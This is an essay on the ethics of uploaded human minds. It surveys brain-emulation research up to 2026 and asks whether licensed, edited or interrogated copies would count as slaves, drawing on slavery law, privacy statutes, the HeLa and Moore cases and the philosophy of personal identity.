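# Slavery and Uploaded Minds: Licensing Copies, Fitting Them to Tasks and Experimenting on Them

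## What is an uploaded mind, and what would count as enslaving one?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a mind that runs on a computer as a working copy of a particular person's brain. The proposed method, whole brain emulation, is to scan the brain in enough detail to build a software model of it, then run the model. Some writers call the result an emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson shortens to "em". The original is the person whose brain was scanned. "Digital mind" is a broader term that also covers minds programmers design from scratch. Nobody has uploaded a human being, or even a mouse, and the technology may be decades away or may never arrive. People debate the ethics anyway because a successful upload would be someone with a human past and perhaps human feelings, whom a company could store on a disk and duplicate.

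*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs, so a convincing imitation of a person isn't necessarily an emulation. The distinction comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

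### From a brain to a running model

Ideally, researchers first record which neurons fire and when in the living brain, because they can't get this information from anatomy and will need it to check the finished model. They map the wiring after the brain is dead. Technicians chemically fix the tissue to preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section under an electron microscope.

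Early scans would probably destroy the brain, because scanners that leave the skull closed, such as functional MRI, can't pick out single neurons, let alone synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. Among newer methods, X-ray microscopy can image thicker slices, and expansion microscopy swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, but both still require removing the tissue from the head. So the person scanned for an early upload would most likely be dead before the upload first ran, and nobody could ask what he or she had meant to agree to.

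In the next step, reconstruction, software lines up the images and follows every branch of every neuron through thousands of slices. People then check for places where it has fused two cells or cut a branch short. The result is a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which and at how many points. Synapses are thought to hold memories, so Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that connections missed in reconstruction could show up later as amnesia in the upload.

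A connectome by itself doesn't do anything. Modellers have to add a rule for how each cell behaves, and the best-known model of the whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has a very simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each neuron has a voltage v that drifts back to a resting level v₀ unless input g pushes it away:

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reuse this model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* and give its constants. The resting level is −52 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike raises g in each downstream neuron if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it if the sender is inhibitory, by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the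 two. Every neuron has the same constants. Only the map and the synapse counts come from measuring this particular brain; a machine-learning model predicted from the images whether each cell excites or inhibits.

The last step is to run the model, which in practice means giving it a robotic or simulated body. The surroundings stimulate the model's sensory neurons, its motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next.

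### Where emulation stands in 2026

Among adult animals with at all complicated behaviour, the fruit fly is the one whose brain has been mapped and modelled most fully. A consortium published the wiring of a whole female brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of the fly's entire nervous system came out in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, and a complete map of the male's, with 166,700 neurons, followed in *Cell* in September. Of the 164 predictions from Shiu's model of the female brain that experimenters could check, 91% held, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?") in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Those predictions covered feeding and antenna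 grooming, which are a small part of what a fly does.

Minnick and colleagues went further in a preprint of October 2026. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, kept Shiu's constants, and did no training. They then put the network into a simulated body in arenas with 32 sources of odour, and it reached 95% of them. When they shuffled the connections, so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs but got different partners, it reached 18%. This is decent evidence that the measured wiring carries information about behaviour, but it is weakened by the two hand-written rules that join the network to the body. One of these rules calculates the turn from the difference in odour between left and right, so the network determines only whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour, and how strongly. The model also differs from a living fly in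 places. A smell activates 68% of its Kenyon cells (neurons that encode odours), against 5 to 10% in the animal.

Companies claim much more than this. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual insect walking, grooming itself and eating. It planned to follow with a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Its engineers joined Shiu's brain model to published models of the fly's visual system and body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The brain model only sends those controllers a few signals, such as those for turning and speed, and the engineers set the weight of each signal by hand. Learning,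 hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. As of mid-October, Троицкий вариант — Наука had found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded within weeks with what they called a digital sphinx. They attached a simulated roundworm nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the connection, and the fly walked convincingly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might do as well as Eon's if engineers connected it the same way. Shiu, a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report* and now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to the same outlet that Eon's result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

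Maps of brains larger than the fly's cover only small pieces. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Recordings of living brains are even less complete. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, even in the roundworm.

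Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might guess. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a supercomputer in Shenzhen to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as in a human brain. But they derived the network from MRI and diffusion imaging, which show only brain regions and the tracts between them. Their software generated the individual synapses, so the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

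Estimates of how long the rest will take are guesses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, and that a human brain may run on a computer within a few decades. Researchers cited in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect the mouse map alone to take 10 to 15 years. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed there, points out that scientists have the complete wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons but still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity.

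### What an operator can do to a mind in software

If uploading works one day, an upload's entire state at any instant will be a very long list of numbers, each with a finite number of digits. Whoever controls the computer (the operator) will be able to do anything to that list that people can do to a file.

An upload can be copied exactly. A scan is the stored file from which an upload can start, and it has no experiences while it sits on a disk. A copy is a running upload that someone has started from a scan or from another upload. Two copies of one person share a past up to the moment of branching, then grow apart because different things happen to them. An operator can pause a copy, which would notice only that the clock had jumped, or reset it to an earlier saved state, which removes everything it has learned and remembered since. The operator can also change how fast a copy runs. With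 enough hardware, an upload might live through a month of subjective time (time as it experiences it) in a day. Finally, the operator can edit a copy or delete it. Deletion ends that copy and, if no scan or other copy survives, removes the last trace of that mind.

Minnick and colleagues did some of these things to their fly as routine laboratory work. They ran twenty separate flies from the same wiring. When they removed the mushroom body, a brain structure involved in learning about smells, the fly walked as well as before but stopped finding odour sources. When they then fixed one number, the balance between approach and avoidance, its approach behaviour returned. Weakening a single class of synapse made the fly turn away from an odour it used to seek. A human brain is unlikely to have a single setting like that. Still, if wants depend on synapses and the operator can change the synapses,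 then an upload's wants can in principle be edited.

Files can also spread beyond the people who made them. When the map of the male fly came out, outside engineers promptly had it playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A person's scan would be about as easy to repurpose once it leaked, and that could damage the person's reputation.

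### Would an upload count morally?

The ethical questions about uploads arise only if an upload is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for its own sake. If it is not, deleting it does not wrong it, just as deleting a spreadsheet does not wrong the spreadsheet.

The case for thinking so starts from functional organisation. If the emulation is a good one, its parts stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the original's brain, and it will complain of a headache for the same internal reasons as the original would. Linssen and Koene write that such an individual would feel, be self-aware and potentially have a claim to human rights. However, they take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom, and both work for a foundation devoted to "substrate-independent minds", so they are stating their position more than defending it. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025)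 openly states the broadly functionalist premise behind this position, which is that what makes a mind is how its parts work together, whatever they are made of.

David Chalmers gave the best-known version of an argument for that premise. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. You notice nothing, and you talk and behave throughout just as you would have with your neurons. If your experience has gone by the end, then either it vanished all at once when one particular chip went in, or it faded gradually while you sincerely insisted that your toothache hurt as much as ever. Neither is impossible, but both seem harder to believe than that you still have experiences.

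John Searle's old objection to this is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A computer that calculates a brain's voltages may likewise describe pain without containing any. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that he doubts even a full account of the brain's neurons and their interactions would easily explain why we feel anything. His colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper grants that a detailed enough simulation could in theory be conscious, but she says no theory of consciousness is good enough for us to trust a measurement of it. She also says that she is her body as much as her thoughts.

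The rainstorm comparison isn't decisive, because a simulated calculator really does add. The question is whether pain is more like wetness or more like addition, and nobody knows how to test that by experiment, since a faithful upload would report pain in either case. We can check whether a model matches the causes inside a brain, which the functional argument requires. Lifelike behavior isn't enough to show this, since the digital sphinx walked like a fly with entirely the wrong insides. A chatbot that sounds like a dead relative also matches only outward behavior, so the functional argument doesn't apply to it.

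The precautionary reply leaves open whether uploads have experiences and compares the two possible mistakes. If people protect uploads that have none, they lose some work and money. If they wrongly treat uploads as having none, they may have tormented or killed someone, possibly many thousands of times over, since uploads are so easy to copy. Even a modest probability of experience is therefore a reason for protection (Sandberg's research ethics builds on a similar thought). The reply doesn't settle how much protection a given probability justifies, which is awkward for half-working emulations or crude models of insects. For a faithful emulation of a human being, though, it seems to me hard to reject, because doing so would take great confidence in the rainstorm argument.

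### Ownership and menace

Assuming that condition is met, international law offers a starting point for deciding when an upload would be a slave. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Forced labour is a separate wrong, which the International Labour Organization's Convention No. 29 of 1930 defines as work or service exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and not offered voluntarily. Both definitions refer to persons. Whether an upload is legally a person is a separate question, but one can still ask whether its situation fits either definition.

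Take an upload that keeps a company's books. It can't leave the company's computer, it receives no pay, and the operator can delete it at will.

The missing wage is weak evidence of slavery, because volunteers work for nothing and some slaves in history have earned money. Confinement is stronger evidence, but every upload has to run on some machine, much as everyone else has to live in some body, so the important question is who chooses the machine. If the bookkeeper could demand a transfer to another host and the operator had to comply, its dependence would look more like a tenant's. It can't, so the operator decides where it exists and what it does there, and keeps what it produces, as an owner does with equipment.

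Deletion is the most owner-like power of the lot. A nurse is physically able to switch off a ventilator, and nobody thinks that she owns the patient, because she has no right to do it on a whim. The operator does. One could object that the Convention covers powers that someone "exercises", and that he hasn't deleted anyone yet. But he is already exercising the powers to hold the bookkeeper, use it and take the proceeds, and the wording "any or all" means that he needn't exercise every one. So the bookkeeper fits the definition of a slave, on the facts given. (Hanson splits slavery into separate property rights, which would let a law permit some of these powers and forbid others.)

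Forced labour is harder to establish, because the same facts leave both of its elements open. The first element is that the work is exacted by threat. The operator makes a severe threat if he says "finish the accounts or I delete you", and he may not need to say it if the bookkeeper has seen what happens to idle copies. But if he would keep the bookkeeper running whether or not it worked, and it knows this, the first element is not met. The second element depends on whether the bookkeeper offered its work. The original may have done so before the scan, but it is disputed whether that offer can count as the copy's own.

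The two tests can therefore give different answers about the same upload. An uploaded bookkeeper that loves its work and has never been threatened may not be a forced labourer, even though its operator holds every power an owner would. Conversely, an upload with wages and a guaranteed right to change hosts might still do one particular job only because somebody has threatened to wipe its memories.

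### Three ways to exploit an upload

An upload could end up in the bookkeeper's position, or close to it, in more than one way. One is through a copy licence, an agreement that lets someone run copies of a person for stated purposes and on stated terms, with the original's consent as the justification. This requires no editing or secret research. An accountant could license ten copies of herself for the tax season, and each would start work exactly as she was on the day of the scan.

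Task-specialisation means selecting, training or editing a mind so that it is able and willing to do one kind of work. It raises a worry like the one philosophers call adaptive preference in humans, as when a captive comes to want only what captivity allows. Task-specialisation can be done without licensing or experiments. For example, a man could run a copy of himself on his own computer and, with its agreement, edit it to enjoy his paperwork.

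The remaining practice is searching copies or experimenting on them without consent. The operator wants information from the mind or wants to see how it reacts, and may have no job for it. Someone with a stolen scan could start a copy, question it about its passwords for an afternoon and delete it by evening, without any contract and without altering its wishes.

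## What control does a person keep over a scan of their own brain?

A stored scan is a file, and the person it was made from can lose control of it in the same ways as any other file. The thief who questioned a stolen copy about its passwords could instead have sold the scan, posted it online, or searched it for the passwords without running the copy.

A person whose brain scan is stolen may still have the scan and never find out that the thief has a copy. Getting a stolen disk back doesn't put things right as getting a watch back would, because the disk doesn't show how many copies the thief made.

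The raw images from a scan are too large to steal easily, but the finished model is much smaller. The two zettabytes of microscope images would fill about 67 million 30-terabyte hard drives, too many to smuggle out of a building. The model needs only the cells, the connections and their strengths. If each of 100 trillion synapses takes ten bytes, which is a plausible guess, the model comes to one petabyte and would fit on 34 drives, few enough to carry in a car.

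Ownership is also unclear. The laboratory probably owns the disks, may treat the model as a trade secret, and may have a contract that says who can use it. Common-law courts have traditionally recognised no property in a corpse, but the High Court of Australia held in *Doodeward v Spence* (1908) that someone who lawfully applies work or skill to part of a body may gain a right to keep it, at least against anyone who isn't entitled to bury it. Fixing and slicing a brain takes skill, so the laboratory might gain a right to keep the slices, though a family entitled to bury them might still get them back. The family couldn't claim the data on the same ground, because data can't be buried.

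### Searching a scan and questioning a copy

Suppose a rival firm gets hold of an engineer's scan and wants the design she was working on. It could use software to work out what her synapses encode, without ever running a copy of her. Nobody can do this with a human memory today, because it would take a far more detailed theory of how synapses store facts than neuroscientists have.

A firm could instead start a copy, tell it that it's Monday morning and the team needs the drawings, and listen to its answer. This needs no theory of memory, because an emulation is supposed to work by reproducing the brain's parts, whether or not anyone understands what they encode. So if uploading ever works, firms may well be able to question copies before they can read memories from scans.

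The engineer loses about the same amount of privacy whether the firm searches her scan or starts a copy and questions it, because the firm learns the same secret. But starting a copy also creates somebody new, who wakes up in a machine, hears lies from strangers, and may be deleted once she has answered. If the engineer had agreed to let the firm search her scan, she would have little to complain of, but it is much more doubtful that she could have agreed on the copy's behalf.

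A copy can at least refuse to answer, which a file can't. Reset makes this a weak defence, though. Say each new story the firm tries has a 1% chance of getting the design out of her. After each failure the firm resets her and tries a different story. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The copy doesn't remember earlier interrogations, so she can't learn from the lies that failed, as a human prisoner could.

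In practice, analyzing a scan could be hard to separate from running it. To find out what a piece of a network encodes, an analyst will often give it an input and calculate its response, which is a way of running that piece. Running a few thousand cells from the visual system probably wouldn't produce a conscious mind, but running an entire hemisphere might, since people who have lost a hemisphere to surgery still talk and feel. A cautious but workable rule would be to treat a search as starting a copy once it runs as much of the brain as a patient could have left and still be conscious.

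The harm also depends on what the searcher is looking for. If a company extracts a surgeon's way of tying a knot, it mostly harms her income, because she already performs the skill in front of other people. Memories are more sensitive, and many of them are about other people. A solicitor's scan includes everything she remembers clients telling her in confidence, and she can't waive their privacy by signing a consent form.

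### “Lena”

The best-known account of someone losing control of a brain scan is “Lena” (2021), a short story by qntm, the pen name of the British programmer Sam Hughes. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about a brain image called MMAcevedo. In the story, researchers scan Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate, in 2031, and he survives. By 2049 other research organisations have more than 80 duplicates, each made with permission. Then it comes out that people have been sharing the image and experimenting on it without asking him. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts find that he has no right to control how anyone uses it. By the time the article is written, millions of copies are running at once.

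In the story, permission works for the first 80 duplicates. But every recipient then has the complete file, and only a promise stops them from passing it on. The arithmetic that makes a copy's refusal unlikely to last also applies to a widely shared scan. If each of 80 holders has a 1% chance of leaking the scan in a given year, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them will.

Readers in stickynotememo's forum discussion *Lena by qntm* quote some of the story's nastier passages. Operators get the best cooperation by giving each copy a suitable "current date". They avoid mentioning that the biological Acevedo has died, because the news makes copies withdraw. Copies spend over 99% of their time working on suitable tasks, and they revolt after hundreds of subjective hours. Acevedo himself comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

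Hughes later published an essay called “‘Lena’ isn't about uploading”. One reader in that discussion quotes him describing the story as presenting “a lush, capitalist ideal”. In this ideal, a business reaches its workers only through an API, the interface one program uses to request work from another, and so stops perceiving them as people. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, also takes the story's theme to be dehumanisation and automation, but he is more interested in how its brain image resembles a generative AI model, since both are tools that people run on demand.

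So it would be a mistake to cite “Lena” as a forecast, because its technology is there to serve the parable. Another reader in stickynotememo's thread points out that the operators repeat their cooperation routine at every start, when they could run it once and save the result. Acevedo also lives for decades after his scan, whereas the first real people to be scanned would probably be dead and unable to sue. The loss of control is still believable, because once the scan exists it takes only a leak and a lost lawsuit, and people have already lost control of pictures and tissue in much the same way.

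### A photograph, a cell line and a spleen

The story's title refers to the "Lenna" picture. In 1973 engineers at the University of Southern California wanted a good test image for image processing, so they scanned the head and shoulders of Lena Forsén from the centrefold of the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. They did not ask her or the magazine for permission. Colleagues elsewhere wanted to compare results on the same picture, and it became a standard test image for decades.

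Forsén had agreed to pose for a magazine, but her picture was then used for something else. For years she didn't seem to mind much. In a 2019 documentary she said that she had retired from modelling long ago and that it was time she retired from tech too. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body that publishes many of the field's journals, stopped accepting papers with the image in 2024. This change of custom came some fifty years late, and it left existing copies of the image on people's computers.

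In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge or consent. She died of the cancer that year, at 31. Her cells became HeLa, the first human cell line to keep reproducing in the laboratory, and researchers worldwide have used it, including in work on the polio vaccine. *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, 2026) reports that her family received nothing and that some of them had no health insurance. Johns Hopkins says it never sold the cells, but many companies hold patents on ways of using them.

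The estate has sued several of these companies for unjust enrichment. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March 2026, all on secret terms. A suit against Ultragenyx is still active, according to the law firm Seeger Weiss. *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) reports that the estate had asked for Viatris's profits and a court order to stop the company using the cells without permission. A person whose brain scan leaked would probably care more about the order than the money, but the case settled without a ruling on whether a court would grant one.

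The HeLa genome is a more encouraging precedent. In March 2013 a European group published the sequence without consulting Lacks's family, although it reveals something about her living descendants' DNA. The researchers took it down after protests. That August the US National Institutes of Health agreed with the family that scientists would have to apply for access to the full data, and that relatives would sit on the committee reviewing applications. A similar committee could protect a stored scan quite well, as long as everyone who had the file followed the committee's decisions.

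Unlike Lacks, John Moore signed a consent form. He went to the University of California, Los Angeles, medical centre in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia, and his physician, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde and a university researcher had already arranged to take pieces of it for research unrelated to his treatment. For seven years Moore travelled back from Seattle for check-ups at which Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Meanwhile Golde made a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 of its shares.

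Justice Panelli (1990), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, took these allegations as true, as courts do when deciding whether a complaint can go forward. He held that Moore could sue over the failure to disclose, because a physician who seeks consent must reveal any research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgement. But Moore couldn't sue for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or using someone else's property. The majority worried that property claims would expose researchers to lawsuits over cells they had received in good faith, and it regarded the patented cell line as legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body.

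The duty to disclose would help some people who sign up for a scan, but it has a large gap. Golde argued that research on cells already outside the body can't affect the patient's medical interests. Panelli agreed if the physician had no research plans when he recommended the operation. By that reasoning, a hospital that scans a dying man's brain only to preserve it, and first thinks of renting out copies ten years later, has concealed nothing from him. A scanning company that isn't his physician might not owe him the duty at all.

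The property half of the ruling could lead to the result in "Lena". If a cell line is distinct from the cells it came from, a laboratory can say that a computer model, which took years of work to build, is distinct from the brain it came from. The worry about innocent researchers also applies to anyone who has downloaded the model in good faith.

Running a copy of a brain scan, unlike growing HeLa cells or printing the Lenna photograph, creates someone who can suffer, if uploads have experiences at all. Moore objected that the wrong people owned his cells, and winning his case would have fixed that. Property law might also settle who keeps a stored scan. But if courts treat a running copy as property, whoever wins the case will own another person, even if the winner is the person who was scanned.

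### Would neural-data law cover a scan?

Privacy law looks more promising, because it can restrict what people do with information without deciding who owns it. Several governments have begun to protect brain data, mostly in response to headsets and implants. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes headsets that record brain waves, to delete the data it held on a former senator, Guido Girardi. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive categories in their consumer privacy acts. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which urges governments to protect mental privacy but doesn't bind them.

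Both American acts define neural data as information from measuring the *activity* of someone's nervous system. Read literally, this covers the recordings researchers would take from the living brain before the scan, and even ten minutes of brain waves from a meditation headband. It leaves out the scan itself, which records the brain's complete wiring, because that is the structure of dead tissue and not activity. Chile's wording has the same problem, although a court there could reason that activity shaped the wiring. UNESCO's text is wider, because it counts tools that measure the structure of the nervous system as neurotechnology.

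A living original would still have some legal protection. California's act gives people rights over personal information that a business could reasonably link to them, which would include a brain scan. They can, for example, have the business delete what it collected from them. Colorado's act makes companies obtain consent before they process sensitive data. However, it treats neural data as a type of biological data, and it limits that class to data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. The firm in the earlier example already knows whose scan it has and wants only her design, so it could argue that this class doesn't apply. Both acts are also aimed at businesses above certain thresholds, so they are little use against a stranger who shares the file on a forum.

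Death removes most of this protection, which matters because the scan is likely to destroy the brain. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, though member states can make their own rules, and France allows people to leave instructions for their data. The American medical privacy rule protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, but it applies only to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so an emulation company with no medical role could fall outside it. The Colorado and California acts give rights to residents of the state, and it's hard to see how someone whose brain has been cut into millions of slices would still count as a resident.

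Memories that a copy forms after it starts running have the least protection. The two state acts protect human beings, and a copy has no nervous system in the ordinary sense. A full log of its simulated neurons would be the most complete record of a mind's activity ever made, but a court might well treat it as the company's server data. Colorado's act also excludes people acting in an employment context, so it would not protect a copy while it worked as a bookkeeper, even if a court accepted that the copy was a person.

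One possible fix is to count everything in a copy's mind as the original's personal data, but this could endanger the copy. Deletion is a standard remedy in privacy law, and Girardi won it. If a living original won the same remedy against a company running his copy, the company would have to kill the copy to comply. Acevedo wants every copy of himself deleted, and it's easy to sympathise, given how people treat them. But he would be deciding for millions of copies, some of whom may want to go on living.

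### When the original and a copy share a secret

Suppose, then, that copies have privacy rights of their own. Suppose also that a woman named Ana is scanned at 40, by some later method that leaves her alive, and that her copy then runs for five years. Both remember an affair Ana had at 30, but each also has five years of memories that the other lacks.

Neither Ana nor her copy should hold the whole right. The case for Ana is that it's her life and her marriage is the one at risk, but the whole right would let her give the operator access to five years of the copy's own thoughts. We wouldn't give a woman that power over her twin sister. If the copy held the whole right, the operator could put heavy pressure on it to agree, because the operator controls whether it runs at all, and the resulting search would expose Ana's affair as well.

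It seems better to divide the right at the branching point. Ana and her copy would each control their own memories formed since then, and an outsider who wanted to search their shared past would need permission from both. The right would cover only searches, so either of them could still talk about the affair, much as either person in a divorced couple can describe the marriage.

Identical twins look like a counterexample to the idea that using memories Ana shares with her copy should require consent from both. Twins share almost all of their DNA, yet we usually let one publish her genome without asking the other. One answer is that a genome mostly gives probabilities, such as the chance of getting a disease, whereas a memory can show what a particular person did on a particular night. A blackmailer could use that memory against Ana or the copy equally well.

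Dividing memories by date is also hard, because brains store memories in overlapping sets of synapses and recalling an old memory can alter it. The operator could list every synapse that has changed since the scan, but some of those changes would come from the copy thinking about the affair, so a search of its newer memories could expose the older ones. The safe rule is that any search of a running copy's mind needs the copy's consent, and Ana's too if it might reach memories from before the branching.

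A stored scan needs a looser rule. If Ana had a thousand copies and each could veto a search, any one of them could stop her doctors from checking her scan for early signs of dementia. So Ana should be able to have the scan examined for her own purposes, and her copies should have a say only when someone wants to pass the shared memories on to outsiders. After her death, the copies have a better claim to control the scan than her heirs, who would normally get it. The copies still have to live with whatever is revealed, and the heirs may be the people she was hiding the affair from.

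All of this depends on a copy being able to refuse and have its refusal respected. An operator who can reset the copy can ask the same question 300 times and keep only the recording in which it agrees. A copy's consent to a search therefore means little unless somebody outside the company can also see the refusals.

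## Can the original's consent bind the copies?

A company that holds a copy licence may think it needn't ask a copy for consent because the copy has already given it. Suppose Ruth, the accountant who licenses copies of herself for the tax season, reads the contract on Friday, thinks it over at lunch and signs. That evening a scanner records her brain without killing her, and on Monday the company starts a copy. The copy remembers reading the contract, thinking it over and signing it, and as far as it can tell, it was the one who signed. A human employee who signs on Friday and starts on Monday is in much the same position, and nobody asks her to sign again. So the company argues that every copy has consented, however many it starts.

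The company's argument treats permission and promising as the same thing. If Ruth gives permission for something, she can normally withdraw it, as a patient can stop a dentist halfway through. But a promise is supposed to hold even if she changes her mind. The company wants a promise because a copy that can stop work at any time isn't worth much of a fee.

### What the memory of signing proves

Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that remembering an experience can't be what makes it yours, because you can only remember what already happened to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes how Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit avoided this objection by defining a quasi-memory as an apparent memory of an experience, caused in the right way by that experience, whoever had it. Suppose surgeons gave you an explorer's memory of walking in Antarctica.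 You would remember the cold and the deep snow, but you wouldn't have become the explorer. If they gave you her memory of taking out a mortgage, you wouldn't owe the bank anything.

The copy's memory of Friday is at least a quasi-memory. It shows that somebody signed and that the copy knows the terms, but not that the copy was the one who signed. If remembering were enough, the company could avoid paying the fee by editing a memory of signing into any mind it liked.

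Unlike the Antarctic patient, a copy has all of Ruth's memories, as well as her character and plans. Whether that makes her promise the copy's own depends on what happens when a person branches.

### If every copy is Ruth

It is hard to maintain that every copy is Ruth. If the copies in Leeds and Lagos are both Ruth, they should be the same person, yet only one of them has a headache.

Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity avoids this by dropping the assumption that a person can continue in only one successor. He argues that a stream of consciousness can continue in several, as long as each has at least half of the original's psychological structure. His main evidence comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons have cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Tests suggest that such a patient has two streams of consciousness. Since people can survive the loss of either half,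 it would be strange if this patient did not survive because she still had both. Neuroscientists disagree about whether there are two streams, which weakens this evidence. In any case, the copies share the original's identity only at the moment of copying and then become different selves.

On this theory, Ruth's signature on Friday is as much a part of each copy's past as of her own. But if the company asks her in April to extend the season until June, and she agrees, that agreement isn't part of the past of the copies already running, so she hasn't agreed for them. Even on a theory that suits the company well, then, the licence can't bind copies to anything Ruth accepted after the scan.

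Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, uses the distinction between types and tokens to allow for branching. If "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page has twenty tokens of one word type. There could likewise be one Ruth type with a hundred tokens, one of them made of flesh. Walker is mostly concerned with criminal punishment. Someone might commit a murder, have himself duplicated and let the first body die. If duplicates are always new people, nobody is left to punish. If tokens must answer for the crimes of their type, it's natural to think they must also keep its promises.

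But the individual copies, the tokens, do the work. Burning a copy of *Hamlet* doesn't damage the play, and working on a Thursday night tires a particular copy of Ruth, not the Ruth type. The fee goes into an account that only the biological Ruth can use, so a company that tells the copy "you've been paid" is relying on a confusion between the type and the token. The type/token view may explain why a copy has to answer for the contract, but it doesn't make the contract fair to the copy.

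If every copy is Ruth, the copy also gets Ruth's right to resign. Had she gone to work in person, she could have walked out in the second week. The company might have sued her for breach, but common-law courts generally award money in such cases and won't order an employee to go on working. The company can't claim her signature for the copy and leave her right to resign behind. (There are also limits on what she could have signed away in person, which matter for slavery contracts.)

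Telling the copy that it owes it to itself to finish wouldn't help either. Philosophers have often thought duties to oneself paradoxical, because the person who is owed the duty could release herself from it. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that people can do this. If the copy is Ruth, it can therefore drop anything that Ruth demanded only of herself, but it can't cancel what she owes the company. That debt is real on this account, but the copy has no money, so the obvious person to ask for a refund is the Ruth who has the fee.

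### If no copy is Ruth

Eric Olson and others hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. An upload isn't an animal. Olson points out that uploading is meant to move us into computers, not just create new people there, and that this depends on the common assumption that identity consists in psychological continuity. If that assumption is wrong, Ruth's scan produced new people who think they're Ruth. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that a person could be uploaded only if a mind were an abstract object that could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, so if they're right, the copies aren't Ruth.

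Some philosophers accept that psychological continuity preserves identity but add that a person can have only one successor, so if there are several copies of Ruth, none of them is Ruth. Suppose that the scan killed Ruth, and on Monday the company starts one copy. On this view, the copy is Ruth and has to keep her promises. On Tuesday the company starts a second copy in a different city. Now neither copy is Ruth, and the first no longer has to keep her promises, although nothing has happened to it. It's hard to believe that an obligation could vanish this way, which is a reason to doubt that promises depend on strict identity.

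Still, if a less fragile argument, such as Olson's, shows that no copy is Ruth, then the copy has promised nothing. It hasn't given permission either, because Ruth can't agree to a season of unpaid work on behalf of another adult. Parents do consent for their children, but they are supposed to do it for the children's good. The company can't use Ruth's signature to show what the copy would have agreed to, because she signed expecting to go home with the money, and the copy has to do the unpaid work.

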